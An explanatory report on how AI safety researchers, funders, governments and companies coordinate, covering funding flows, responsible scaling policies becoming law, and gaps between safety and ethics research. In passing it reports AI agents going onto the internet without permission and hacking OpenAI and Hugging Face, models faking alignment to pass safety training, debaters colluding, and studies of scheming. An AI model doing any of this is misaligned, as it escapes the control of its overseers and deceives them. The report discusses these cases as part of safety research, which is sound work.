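# Coordination in AI safety: how researchers, funders, governments and companies understand each other's work

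## Who takes part in AI safety, and what would a shared picture of it be?

AI safety is the work of reducing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms people worry about range from criminals using AI models to break into computers to AI systems acting against the wishes of those who run them. Some of the work is research into making models behave as intended and noticing when they do not. The rest is testing, rule-making, grant-making, teaching and political campaigning. The people and organisations that do this work, and those that fund, host or regulate them, make up the AI safety ecosystem. Nobody directs it. A researcher in Toronto, a grantmaker in San Francisco and an official in London may be working on the same problem at the same time, and whether they know it depends largely on who has talked to whom.

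Coordination in this field is mostly about how much the actors can find out about one another's work and what changes when they do.

### What the actors give one another

Seven kinds of actor do most of the work, and each depends on the others for something it lacks.

| Actor | What it supplies | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams inside frontier AI companies | Access to the newest models, computing power, first-hand reports of failures | Outside scrutiny, new methods, recruits |
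| Independent research nonprofits | Tests and investigations by people who do not work for the developer | Money, access to models |
| University researchers | New methods, students, criticism | Computing power, access to models, grants |
| Philanthropic funders | Money, often before a government or company will pay | Evidence about what works |
| Government institutes | Public money, testing staff, advice to ministers and lawmakers | Access to models, technical evidence |
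| Training programmes | New researchers and policy staff | Senior people to act as mentors, jobs for graduates |
| Campaign groups | Public pressure for new laws | Evidence, experts whom voters and politicians trust |

Legal force comes from legislatures and regulators, which the other actors try to inform or to push.

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. Their safety teams work closest to the models and usually see failures first. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) went onto the internet without permission. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), the worst case was at OpenAI, where swarms of agents hacked both the company and Hugging Face, an open-source software platform.

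OpenAI then brought in outside investigators, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Part of Redwood's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, so a foundation with no part in the incident had helped to pay for the investigators. The Next Web saw a weakness in this arrangement. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Money for scrutinising the companies would then rise and fall with the companies' own value. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that when Coefficient invests in for-profit AI companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. This partly addresses the problem by removing Coefficient's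 own stake, but it doesn't affect other donors whose wealth is in the same shares.

Funders give very uneven amounts. Manifund, a platform for funding projects, estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025 and the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million.

The Alignment Project brings together governments, companies and philanthropic funds to support research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, launched the project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Its funding has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute has announced the first 60 grantees. The institute lists its Canadian and Australian counterparts, Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds among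 the backers, and offers researchers up to £1 million each. According to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Amazon's cloud business contributed up to £5 million of computing credits for experiments that universities could not normally afford, and the British institute's alignment staff can help with the projects.

Some organisations fit more than one category in the table. BlueDot Impact is a training organisation, but in September 2026 it took over Coefficient's grants for people moving into AI safety careers, so it is now a funder as well. OpenAI is even harder to classify, because what it wants from AI safety depends on which part of OpenAI is meant. The company helps fund the Alignment Project, while its president, Greg Brockman, co-founded Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against supporters of AI regulation.

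On the other side of that political fight, the committee Tomorrow Together backs candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres. It won all six races it spent money on in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*. Voters also sided against data centres in 44 of the 45 local and state ballot questions with complete counts. It is unclear how much of this was about AI risk. The campaigns against data centres have mostly been about noise, the environment and electricity bills, and the Center for AI Safety doubts that blocking construction in some states would stop AI development. Still, campaigners had found a way to influence lawmakers that researchers do not have.

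The list fits the United States and Britain much better than it fits China. Independent safety groups in China have "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, although the country has hundreds of billionaires. This is partly because China's 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which welcomes private money for schools and hospitals but is wary of independent organisations with their own agendas. The state therefore leads, alongside university researchers and some companies that sell safety as a service. A Western nonprofit may find that its nearest Chinese equivalent is a ministry or a professor.

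### From a small circle to a crowded field

The exchange used to be simpler because most of the people in it knew each other. A few philosophers and mathematicians began to study the dangers of very intelligent machines in the 2000s, at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Policy work came later. Anton Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* traces it to two overlapping communities: effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and rationalists, a largely online circle devoted to clear reasoning. They took AI seriously when few others would. Their organisations relied on very few funders, mainly Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and, for a time, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They found staff through a handful of career programmes, mostly at leading English-speaking universities.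 The same people decided which organisations should be started, and founders copied designs that had already worked.

Leicht considers this first phase astonishingly successful, but thinks it left the field too uniform for the politics that followed. It also made coordination easy, because when a few dozen people fund, advise and hire for most of a field, they know from memory who is doing what.

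That became impossible within about two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which brought AI to the attention of politicians. FTX collapsed the same month, ending its grants. From late 2023 governments began to set up AI safety institutes, starting with Britain and the United States. New funders and dozens of small specialist groups followed. In its main 2026 round the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mostly to work on AI risk, recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations. There are 6,441 possible pairs among 114 organisations, compared with 45 among ten. Not every pair needs to talk, but it is hard to tell in advance which conversations matter.

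The newcomers also have less in common. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US National Academies committee, lists reasons why hastily assembled teams struggle to form a common picture in military operations involving several services. The members work in different places, use different terms, have different training, and come and go at different times. Their goals may be vague and their lines of communication unclear, some hold security clearances that others lack, and they have not worked together long enough to know each other's strengths. Nearly all of this applies to AI safety now, with company secrecy restricting access to information much as clearances do in an army.

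### Three levels of awareness

The committee took its idea of a common picture from Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied how combat pilots keep track of their surroundings. Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the relevant things nearby, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do in the near future. For example, a pilot sees another aircraft, recognises that its position makes it a threat, and expects it to turn and attack.

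A single grant can show the same three levels in AI safety. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving disclosed a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. The first level is knowing that the grant exists, and even this can be hard. Manifund found that Coefficient's public grants database lists neither this grant nor a $160 million one to an organisation named Resolution, so someone who relied on the database alone would have missed more than $230 million in grants.

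The grant means different things to different groups. To a university group planning similar experiments, it might mean a rival with far more staff, or a source of tools and results to build on. To an AI company, it means a larger team to call when something goes wrong. This meaning is the second level, where two people with the same facts can disagree because they judge them against different goals.

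The third level is a forecast. Redwood will probably hire, and because experienced researchers are scarce, smaller groups should expect to lose some candidates to it. In two years Redwood will need new money, and how much is available may depend on those stock market listings. The forecast is uncertain, but a training programme that makes it in 2026 can start preparing people for jobs in 2027 before they are advertised.

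Endsley's work also distinguishes good team awareness from shared awareness. A team has good awareness when each member knows what they need to know for their own job. Its awareness is shared to the degree that members have the same understanding of the matters that more than one of them needs to know about. This overlap can be small. An interpretability researcher, who studies the inner workings of AI models, does not need to know a funder's payment schedule. Both may need to know whether a company is about to close off access to its models, and problems arise if one thinks it is and the other thinks it is not.

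The definition only partly fits AI safety, because the field lacks a flight crew's single mission and assigned roles, and many of its members would object if somebody tried to assign them. Under a looser definition, actors have shared situational awareness when they hold compatible and reasonably accurate pictures of who is doing what, how the efforts affect one another, and what is likely to happen next. "Situational awareness" here does not refer to an AI model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, which is another use of the term, or to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of that title on the future of AI.

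"Accurate" matters as much as "compatible" in that definition. If a pilot and a navigator disagree about where they are, one of them will eventually speak up and they can check, but if they agree on the wrong position, nothing prompts them to check until they are already in danger. The same could easily happen in a field where everybody reads the same newsletter and trusts the same funder's judgement.

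### Common knowledge, agreement and plans

People who call for better coordination often want something stronger than a shared picture or different from it, and what would count as success depends on what they want.

Common knowledge is stronger than what philosophers call mutual knowledge, which a group has when everyone in it knows a fact. For the fact to be common knowledge, everyone must also know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class of students who each know that the instructor will be late, though each may believe that she alone knows it. Once one student says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

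The extra layers can change what people do, as an old puzzle shows. Several diners are eating spareribs, and exactly two have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except her own, so they all know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring, because each messy diner sees one messy face and thinks it may be the only one. But a lone messy diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. Since nobody did, each of the two works out that her own face must be messy too, and both wipe at the second ring. With *k* messy diners, it takes *k* rings. Nobody would have moved without the cook's announcement, even though the two messy diners and everyone else already knew what he told them.

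Much everyday coordination in AI safety needs less than this. A funder who wants to avoid paying for a study that someone else is already funding has to know about the other grant, but it hardly matters what the other funder knows about her. A slowdown in AI development requires more. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did must expect them to do so, and they will do so only if they expect the same of it. Public statements can therefore do more than private understanding. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI companies then called openly for a slowdown, as Texas Public Radio reported. The executives may well have known of each other's worries before, but after these public statements each also knew that the others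 knew.

Even then, they might not act, for a reason the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume illustrated with two farmers. The farmers need each other's help with the harvest, and their corn ripens at different times. If the farmer with the later crop helps first, her neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once his own corn is in. She foresees this and doesn't help him, so he doesn't help her, and both lose corn they could have saved. They fail to cooperate because they understand each other's situation. AI companies in a race could be in the same position, in which case better information alone would not be enough and they would need a way to make their promises binding.

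A shared picture also doesn't require shared goals. One of the liveliest disputes in the field in late 2026 was whether to persuade AI developers to stop advancing their models or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. People on the two sides can agree about which company is ahead, how fast its models are improving and who funds whom, and still want opposite things. The same is true of outright opponents such as Leading the Future and Tomorrow Together, which presumably follow each other's spending closely. Some groups keep their plans to themselves partly because a picture that helps allies divide up the work also helps opponents obstruct it.

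A shared picture also differs from a central plan, which assigns tasks, because it leaves each actor free to choose its own. The Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and foundations, but the researchers it funds do not all follow one theory. When OpenAI joined, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research there, told Computer Weekly that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. Leicht wants similar variety in politics, with some safety groups courting national security officials and others allying with workers who fear for their jobs, because a single organisation that tried both would lose the trust of one side or the other. He adds that the differences between the groups have to be real, since outsiders rarely believe staged ones. Groups that split up in this way need a fair idea of what the others are attempting, if only to avoid all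 taking the same approach.

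## How does one group's work change the value of another's?

Funding two teams to take the same approach to a problem may waste money, or one team may be a sensible backup for the other. To know which, a funder has to ask how the two efforts interact. For example, the second team might fail for the same reasons as the first, or neither result might be useful until someone else does further work.

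### Kinds of interaction

Two efforts are complements if each makes the other more valuable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that independent experts should check AI developers' safety claims against information that the companies don't publish. This requires both skilled auditors and access to companies' records. Without access, auditors could do little more than read the companies' own announcements, and a company that opened its records would gain little trust if nobody was qualified to read them.

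Two efforts are substitutes if each makes the other less needed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both regulate the companies that train the largest AI models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at those companies, describes the two laws as quite similar. The main differences are that New York requires more detailed safety frameworks and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's law mostly adds faster reporting and more detailed frameworks while California's is in place, and it would matter far more if California repealed its law.

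Some work is useful only after other work is done. Several AI companies have tried to specify in advance which capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, would require stronger safeguards. To apply such a threshold, a company needs a way to test whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous, largely because such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Work that takes longer than the gap between two models may never be ready in time for the work that depends on it.

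Groups that aren't in conflict can still hinder each other by needing the same people. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, had 1,300 applicants for its winter 2026 fellowship. It also collects complaints that the field is short of mentors and managers. A new fellowship would easily find applicants, but it might well take its mentors from an existing one. Experienced people also change jobs often. Of the 18 writers and advisers who worked on Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, six had changed jobs by the time it was published, including two who went to Coefficient Giving, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. With each move, one organisation loses an expert and another gains a colleague who knows how people at the first one think.

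Public attention is scarce too. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post from October 2023, criticised people campaigning to pause AI development for having no coherent policy, at a time when a more concrete proposal "could very much live or die" on public support. Under that proposal, companies would set their own conditions for when to stop. Its later history includes several of these interactions.

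When groups openly oppose each other over legislation, each side's effort cancels some of the other's, and both can spend heavily yet leave the law roughly where it was. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because of objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, was more modest, and AI companies disagreed about it. OpenAI raised concerns, while Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, as La Nación reported in *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Groups can also cause harm without being hostile to each other. When any one of several actors can take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all, which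 is known as the unilateralist's curse.

### Four teams and two parts

A small calculation shows how much these differences matter. Suppose making a certain kind of AI model safe takes both a way to train it (part A) and a way to check that the training worked (part B). Four research teams each choose one part, and each team has an independent 30% chance of solving it.

Suppose a project needs two parts, A and B, and each of four teams chooses one to work on. Each team independently has a 30% chance of success, and a part is completed if at least one team working on it succeeds. If two teams work on each part, both teams on a given part fail 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so each part has a 51% chance of being completed and the project has a 0.51 × 0.51 = 26.0% chance. If three teams work on one part and one on the other, the parts have chances of 65.7% and 30%, and the project's chance is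 0.657 × 0.3 = 19.7%. If all four teams work on the same part, that part has a 76.0% chance, but the project fails however good their work is, because nobody is working on the other part.

Suppose the teams know nothing about each other and each tosses a coin. There are 16 equally likely results: six are two-two splits, eight are three-one and two are four-nil. The average chance of success is (6 × 26.0% + 8 × 19.7% + 2 × 0%) ÷ 16, or 19.6%. Letting the teams see who is working on what, so that they can split evenly, raises their chance of success by about 6 percentage points, or a third, with no extra money or talent.

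The information is most useful to a team that has not yet chosen. If two teams are on A and one is on B, the chance of success is 15.3%. A fourth team raises it to 26.0% by joining B, but only to 19.7% by joining A. However, if three teams on A notice that B has only one and all three switch, nobody is left on A and the chance drops to zero. Each team therefore needs to know what the others are about to do as well as what they are doing now.

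Duplication can be useful. In the two-two split, half the teams are duplicates. Without them, one team would work on each part, and the chance of success would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, about a third of what it is with them.

If solving either A or B is enough instead, the project fails only when all four teams fail. It therefore succeeds 76% of the time however the teams divide themselves, and they gain nothing by telling each other which part they chose. But suppose success needs both parts, and all the teams on a part use the same method, so that they succeed or fail together. Then a part has a 30% chance of being solved whether one team works on it or three.

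| How the teams divide | Success needs both parts | Either part is enough | Success needs both, and teams on a part fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-two | 26.0% | 76.0% | 9.0% |
| Three-one | 19.7% | 76.0% | 9.0% |
| Four-nil | 0% | 76.0% | 0% |
| By coin toss (average) | 19.6% | 76.0% | 7.9% |

Duplication is wasteful when the duplicate projects would fail together, or when they leave another necessary part short of people. Otherwise it can be good insurance. If a funder had a complete list of the four projects but didn't know which column of the table applied, they wouldn't know whether to pay one of the teams to switch to other work. A shared understanding of the projects therefore has to include how they fit together.

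Many AI companies now rely on several imperfect safeguards at once, hoping that one will hold if the others fail. In their analysis of alignment research, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out how much this depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and do so independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

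They then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest techniques shared almost all their weaknesses. The first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a model's answers and trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The second has another AI do the rating, following written principles, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. A model that only pretended to share its developers' goals might get past all three, even though they would look like independent approaches on a list of projects.

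Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, which could expose a model that is pretending, but the debaters might secretly cooperate. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. It avoids the problem of cooperating debaters, but a model that learned to deceive early in training might fool it. The only weakness on the list that both share is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument rather than experiments, and nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model. Other researchers could reasonably fill in the table differently, so people who agree on the list of projects may still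 disagree about which ones back each other up.

Laws can fail together as well. If one state repealed SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the other law would remain. But a single federal law overriding state AI rules could remove both, leaving European rules in place. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at a uniform national policy, which Broadband Breakfast described as a threat to SB 53.

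### The deployment problem

Suppose the teams solve both parts and publish a training method that reliably makes models do what their developers intend. The method won't make the world safer until AI companies use it. To do that, they have to read the paper, rebuild their training systems, collect new data and pay to retrain their models. They may have to accept a less capable product while a rival carries on as before. Somebody also has to check that they have adopted the method. The deployment problem is how to get every relevant developer to adopt a safety method once it exists.

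Dung and Mai treat a high "safety tax", the money or performance lost by making a system safe, as one way a technique can fail. One technique they compared is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. It has few of the other weaknesses, but for the foreseeable future it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so private companies afraid of falling behind are unlikely to build it. Dung and Mai suggest that a publicly funded project might. On this view, research that lowers a method's safety tax and political work that gets companies to accept the tax are partly substitutes, because either can lead companies to adopt the method.

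The problem gets harder as the number of developers grows. If five companies could each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 80% chance of adopting the method, the chance that all five adopt it is only 33%. Raising each company's chance to 95%, perhaps through a law, raises the chance that all five adopt it to 77%. Improving the method doesn't change either figure unless it also makes adoption easier.

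*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without incentives and accountability for developers. If so, some new safety funding would do more good helping developers adopt existing methods than paying for new ones. It is less clear who should receive that money, since researchers outside the companies have no authority over training and lawmakers may never hear of a given method. This is one reason some people want a single plan for the whole field that names who is responsible for each step.

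### How company safety policies became law

One idea did get most of the way from a nonprofit to the statute book, and it took about two years. It began with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that in 2023 was still called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each AI developer should publish a policy with five components:

- limits: the signs of dangerous capability that would make it unsafe to continue
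- protections: the safeguards the developer needs at its current level
- evaluation: tests that would catch early warnings
- response: a readiness to pause if safeguards could not keep up
- accountability: ways for outsiders to check that the developer was keeping its word

METR had been discussing the idea privately with several organisations when Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. METR published its own explanation a week later, so the idea first spread through conversation rather than a public document.

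METR expected companies' voluntary policies to be insufficient, but hoped they would complement regulation by letting companies try out tests and procedures that governments could later require. Some readers feared that politicians would instead accept the policies as a substitute for a law. In October 2023 METR changed its page to make clear that it did not want that.

Anthropic had hoped to start what it called a race to the top, and by its account both OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had made the same promises. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025,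 and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

Each company was to set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, as the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Later laws have mostly left the choice to the companies. Under SB 53, a developer describes the thresholds it uses, and under the European Union's code of practice, it defines its own levels of risk, which must be measurable.

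By December 2025 four more companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found 12 published policies. Ten came from the original 16 signatories. The other six, which were not on METR's list, were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. METR found that all 12 policies included measures for releasing models safely and some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development. The other four policies came from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, which had all promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. None of the nine elements METR looked for concerns what the companies would do together.

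A written promise is also weak evidence of how a company will act. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research showing that companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best at labelling AI-generated content and worst at preventing theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

Laws could address this, and parts of the policies soon became binding. The EU's code of practice explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have had to follow it since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement a year later. Meta declined to sign and has to show that it complies with the Act in another way. The code went further on outside testing than most company policies did. It says a developer should bring in independent evaluators for a new model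 unless the model is at least as safe as an earlier one. Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends at least 20 working days of access before release.

After vetoing SB 1047 in California, Newsom convened a group of experts, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies would check it. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around that advice in July 2025, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The law's strictest duties apply to developers that have used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and that earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

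A company or a legislature could easily take the text, adapt it and publish it. METR put an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written mainly to fit the EU code, in the public domain. The adapted versions left out the parts that would have let outsiders check a company's work or forced it to stop.

SB 53 dropped the third-party audits that SB 1047 had included. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the new law. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits might return under the next governor, but they returned sooner. That September, Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). These laws restored some of the accountability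 METR had asked for three years earlier.

In February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to pledge to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, dropped that pledge, and it has not restored it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revised policy the most significant update so far. The company said that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others to act and that governments had moved slowly. It also said that some of the strongest safeguards, such as security that would keep out the most capable state hackers, looked impossible for one company to achieve. One executive said there was no sense in making "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

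This is the company's own account of why it loosened its rules, so it deserves some suspicion. Still, it describes a real missing complement, because a promise to pause is worth much more to everyone, including the company that makes it, if rivals have to pause too. METR anticipated this in 2023. It suggested that a company might carry on if rivals were rushing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic instead rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where the hardest promises would apply. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

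When one company appears to break its safety commitments, other companies' promises may lose value too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any company's. California's SB 53 partly addresses this, because a company that ignores its published framework now risks a fine. But companies write their own frameworks, so the fine also gives them a reason to promise less.

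New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, Singer and colleagues want stronger organisations for testing models, and they want the government to receive more information about serious incidents. In 2023, METR hoped that company policies would give regulators practices to start from and people to hire. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

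## Where does research overlap, leave gaps or fail to connect?

The four teams in the earlier example could divide their work sensibly once they had a list of the four projects and knew how the projects fitted together. Nobody has such a list for AI safety research as a whole, and nobody has measured how much of the work is duplicated. Any figure would be a guess, partly because companies keep some of their results private.

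Researchers have measured narrower things, such as who writes papers with whom, which papers discuss a neighbouring field, and how many tests cover each kind of risk. Most other claims about wasted effort come from interviews and opinion. Some of the people making these claims are well placed to know, but they mostly see their own part of the field.

### Safety and ethics

The best-measured gap is between AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics researchers mostly study harm that AI systems already do, such as when a hospital algorithm refers too few Black patients for extra care. Safety researchers have worried more about what future, more capable systems might do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a long-running complaint from each side. Critics of safety research argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away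 from present harm, while critics of ethics research find its calls for justice too vague for engineers to act on.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to measure how much safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. A chain of five or fewer collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each side, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The gap is real, but it looks much smaller in this comparison than the 83.1% suggests.

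The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. (The paper's abstract gives this as 5% of papers, but the results count authors.) This is weaker evidence than it seems that a few people hold the fields together, because the figure is still 86.4% with random labels. The network depends on a few prolific people whether or not it is divided into safety and ethics. Also, 51% of the authors in the network had keywords from both fields in their work, so about half don't belong neatly to either.

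People can also use each other's ideas without writing papers together. To look for this, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety set combines published papers with preprints (papers released before peer review) from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it discussed the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The table below counts scores of 3 and 4 as "yes" and leaves out 19 papers whose full text the researchers could not get.

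| Category | Discusses the other field in depth | Combines the two fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | No | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't show whether it is deliberate. A paper on making image recognition work in fog would get the lowest marks just because it didn't mention ethics. Without a comparison, such as how often robotics papers discuss computer vision in depth, it is hard to tell whether 95.4% is unusual.

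The scoring was difficult too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons, partly because they changed some of their own scores to be closer to the model's.

The 163 papers outside the disengaged group are more informative, because they show which problems the fields already share. About three-quarters of them, from both fields, are about what safety tests can prove. Ethics researchers complain that many tests lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model believes a statement may only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. The two groups are making much the same complaint, but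 it is most common in papers that don't discuss the other field's arguments.

Some safeguards also conflict with each other. Methods for reducing toxic speech can make a model more biased against marginalised groups, and training a model to both resist attack and protect privacy is harder than training it to do either alone. Somebody needs to work out which safeguards conflict and who is harmed when they do. But none of the 59 bridging papers deals with resistance to attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers cover. Only six of the 163 papers discuss what might go wrong when many AI systems, each safe by itself, interact. Public oversight gets more attention, but mostly in papers from safety. Of the 38 bridging papers from safety, 13 discuss what overseers would need to know and what legal powers they should have, compared with one of the 21 from ethics.

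A safety team that reads only safety papers could easily miss evidence that its own filter is hurting people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Several of these papers reported that toxicity filters and alignment training, both common safety techniques, harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English, but they presented this as an ethics problem. Of the 2,182 papers classed as safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. This is partly because the study counted social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem.

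### Working apart from peer review

Safety researchers have also kept some distance from university computer science. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues against this. Transformer is a friendly critic, since it shares its main funder, Coefficient Giving, with the field. Researchers often publish first on LessWrong, a rationalist web forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where writers must win the trust of existing members to join, even if they work in alignment. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

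Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, keep rediscovering existing methods, though nobody has counted the cases. Groupthink is another problem in a field where colleagues, funders and friends often share the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One group of researchers has compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what they saw. The group takes scheming seriously and wants stricter evidence for it. Politicians and the public also have less reason to trust a blog post than a result that other scientists have checked.

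The main reply is that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for scheming, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT. The other part of the reply is that nonprofits can avoid the vetting that happens inside AI companies. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering, which put researchers off some projects. Many nonprofits can also pay for more computing power than a university.

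Speed is a strong reason to skip peer review for a test of one model, since the model may be out of date before a reviewer replies. It is a weaker reason for a general claim, such as that AI systems tend to scheme, because such a claim should hold for longer and most needs criticism from people who don't already believe it. Researchers can also publish at once and submit the paper for review afterwards, as is common in machine learning.

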